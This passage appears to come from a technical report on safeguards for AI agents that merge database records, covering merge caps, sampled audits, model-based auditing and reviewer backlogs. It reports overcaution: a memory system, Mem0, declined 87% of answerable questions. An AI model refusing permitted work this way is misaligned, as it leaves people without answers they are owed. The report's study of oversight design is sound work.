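A limit on cluster size can contain a merge cascade. In the earlier example, 99 false links joined 300 records into a cluster of 44,850 pairs. With a limit of ten records per cluster, they could form at most 1,350 pairs. A limit also removed nearly all the false pairs in the image collection described earlier. But some entities have many records, so it makes more sense to pause at the limit and check the cluster than to block all further growth. The bans on joining particular Bitcoin clusters were more selective than a size limit because they relied on evidence that the clusters had different owners.

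A cap on merges per hour limits how many false merges an agent can make before someone notices a problem, though it doesn't make any merge more accurate. Suppose 5% of an agent's merges are false. At one merge a second, it makes 4,320 false merges in a day. With a cap of 100 merges an hour, it makes 120. How much the cap helps depends on how quickly someone finds the errors, since even the capped agent makes 10,800 false merges in 90 days. The cap should apply to the whole database, because a company could otherwise exceed it by running several agents.

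### Audits before merges become permanent

Sampling can reveal a high error rate, but it won't find every false merge. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 merges, of which 100 are false. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false merge, but on average it will contain only three, and correcting those leaves 97. The company should therefore keep the whole batch as provisional links until the audit is finished, and hold all of it back if the sample contains too many errors.

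The auditors also need evidence not chosen by the agent, or they may repeat its mistakes. *VMSA* (2026), which describes a system for understanding long videos, shows how easily another model can audit merged records. The system combined 587,736 descriptions of people and things into 36,482 records, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 73 of these, or 0.2%, as mixing different entities. The model may have missed others, so a company would need people to check some of the unflagged records before relying on that figure.

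### When caution does harm

Any safeguard that delays merges leaves more records separate, and missed matches can do more harm than false ones. When Deng and Sinchaisri made their program miss 20% of updates, 37% of queries returned an outdated value, whereas 22.5% lost the current value when the program misfiled 20% of updates instead. An outdated value may be less serious than a lost one because the current value often appears beside it, but a doctor who sees two different doses still has to work out which is right.

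A system can also avoid mistakes by refusing to answer. In Ahuja and colleagues' test, a memory system called Mem0 declined 99% of the questions that had no answer in memory, but also 87% of those that did. DISCERN declined 91% of the unanswerable questions and 3% of the answerable ones. To account for this, Beránek plans to test the supervisor by counting both the cases it resolves correctly and the false merges it allows.

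False alarms also take up reviewers' time. On a sample of 48 more natural pairs, MELD caught all eight contradictions but also flagged about 13 pairs that didn't conflict. If an agent defers 1,000 pairs a day and a reviewer can handle 720, the backlog grows by about 70,000 in a working year. The reviewer will then be under pressure to approve pairs without reading them properly.

A company can shorten the review queue by leaving low-risk links provisional indefinitely. Reviewers can then focus on pairs where wrongly merging the records or wrongly keeping them separate would be serious.
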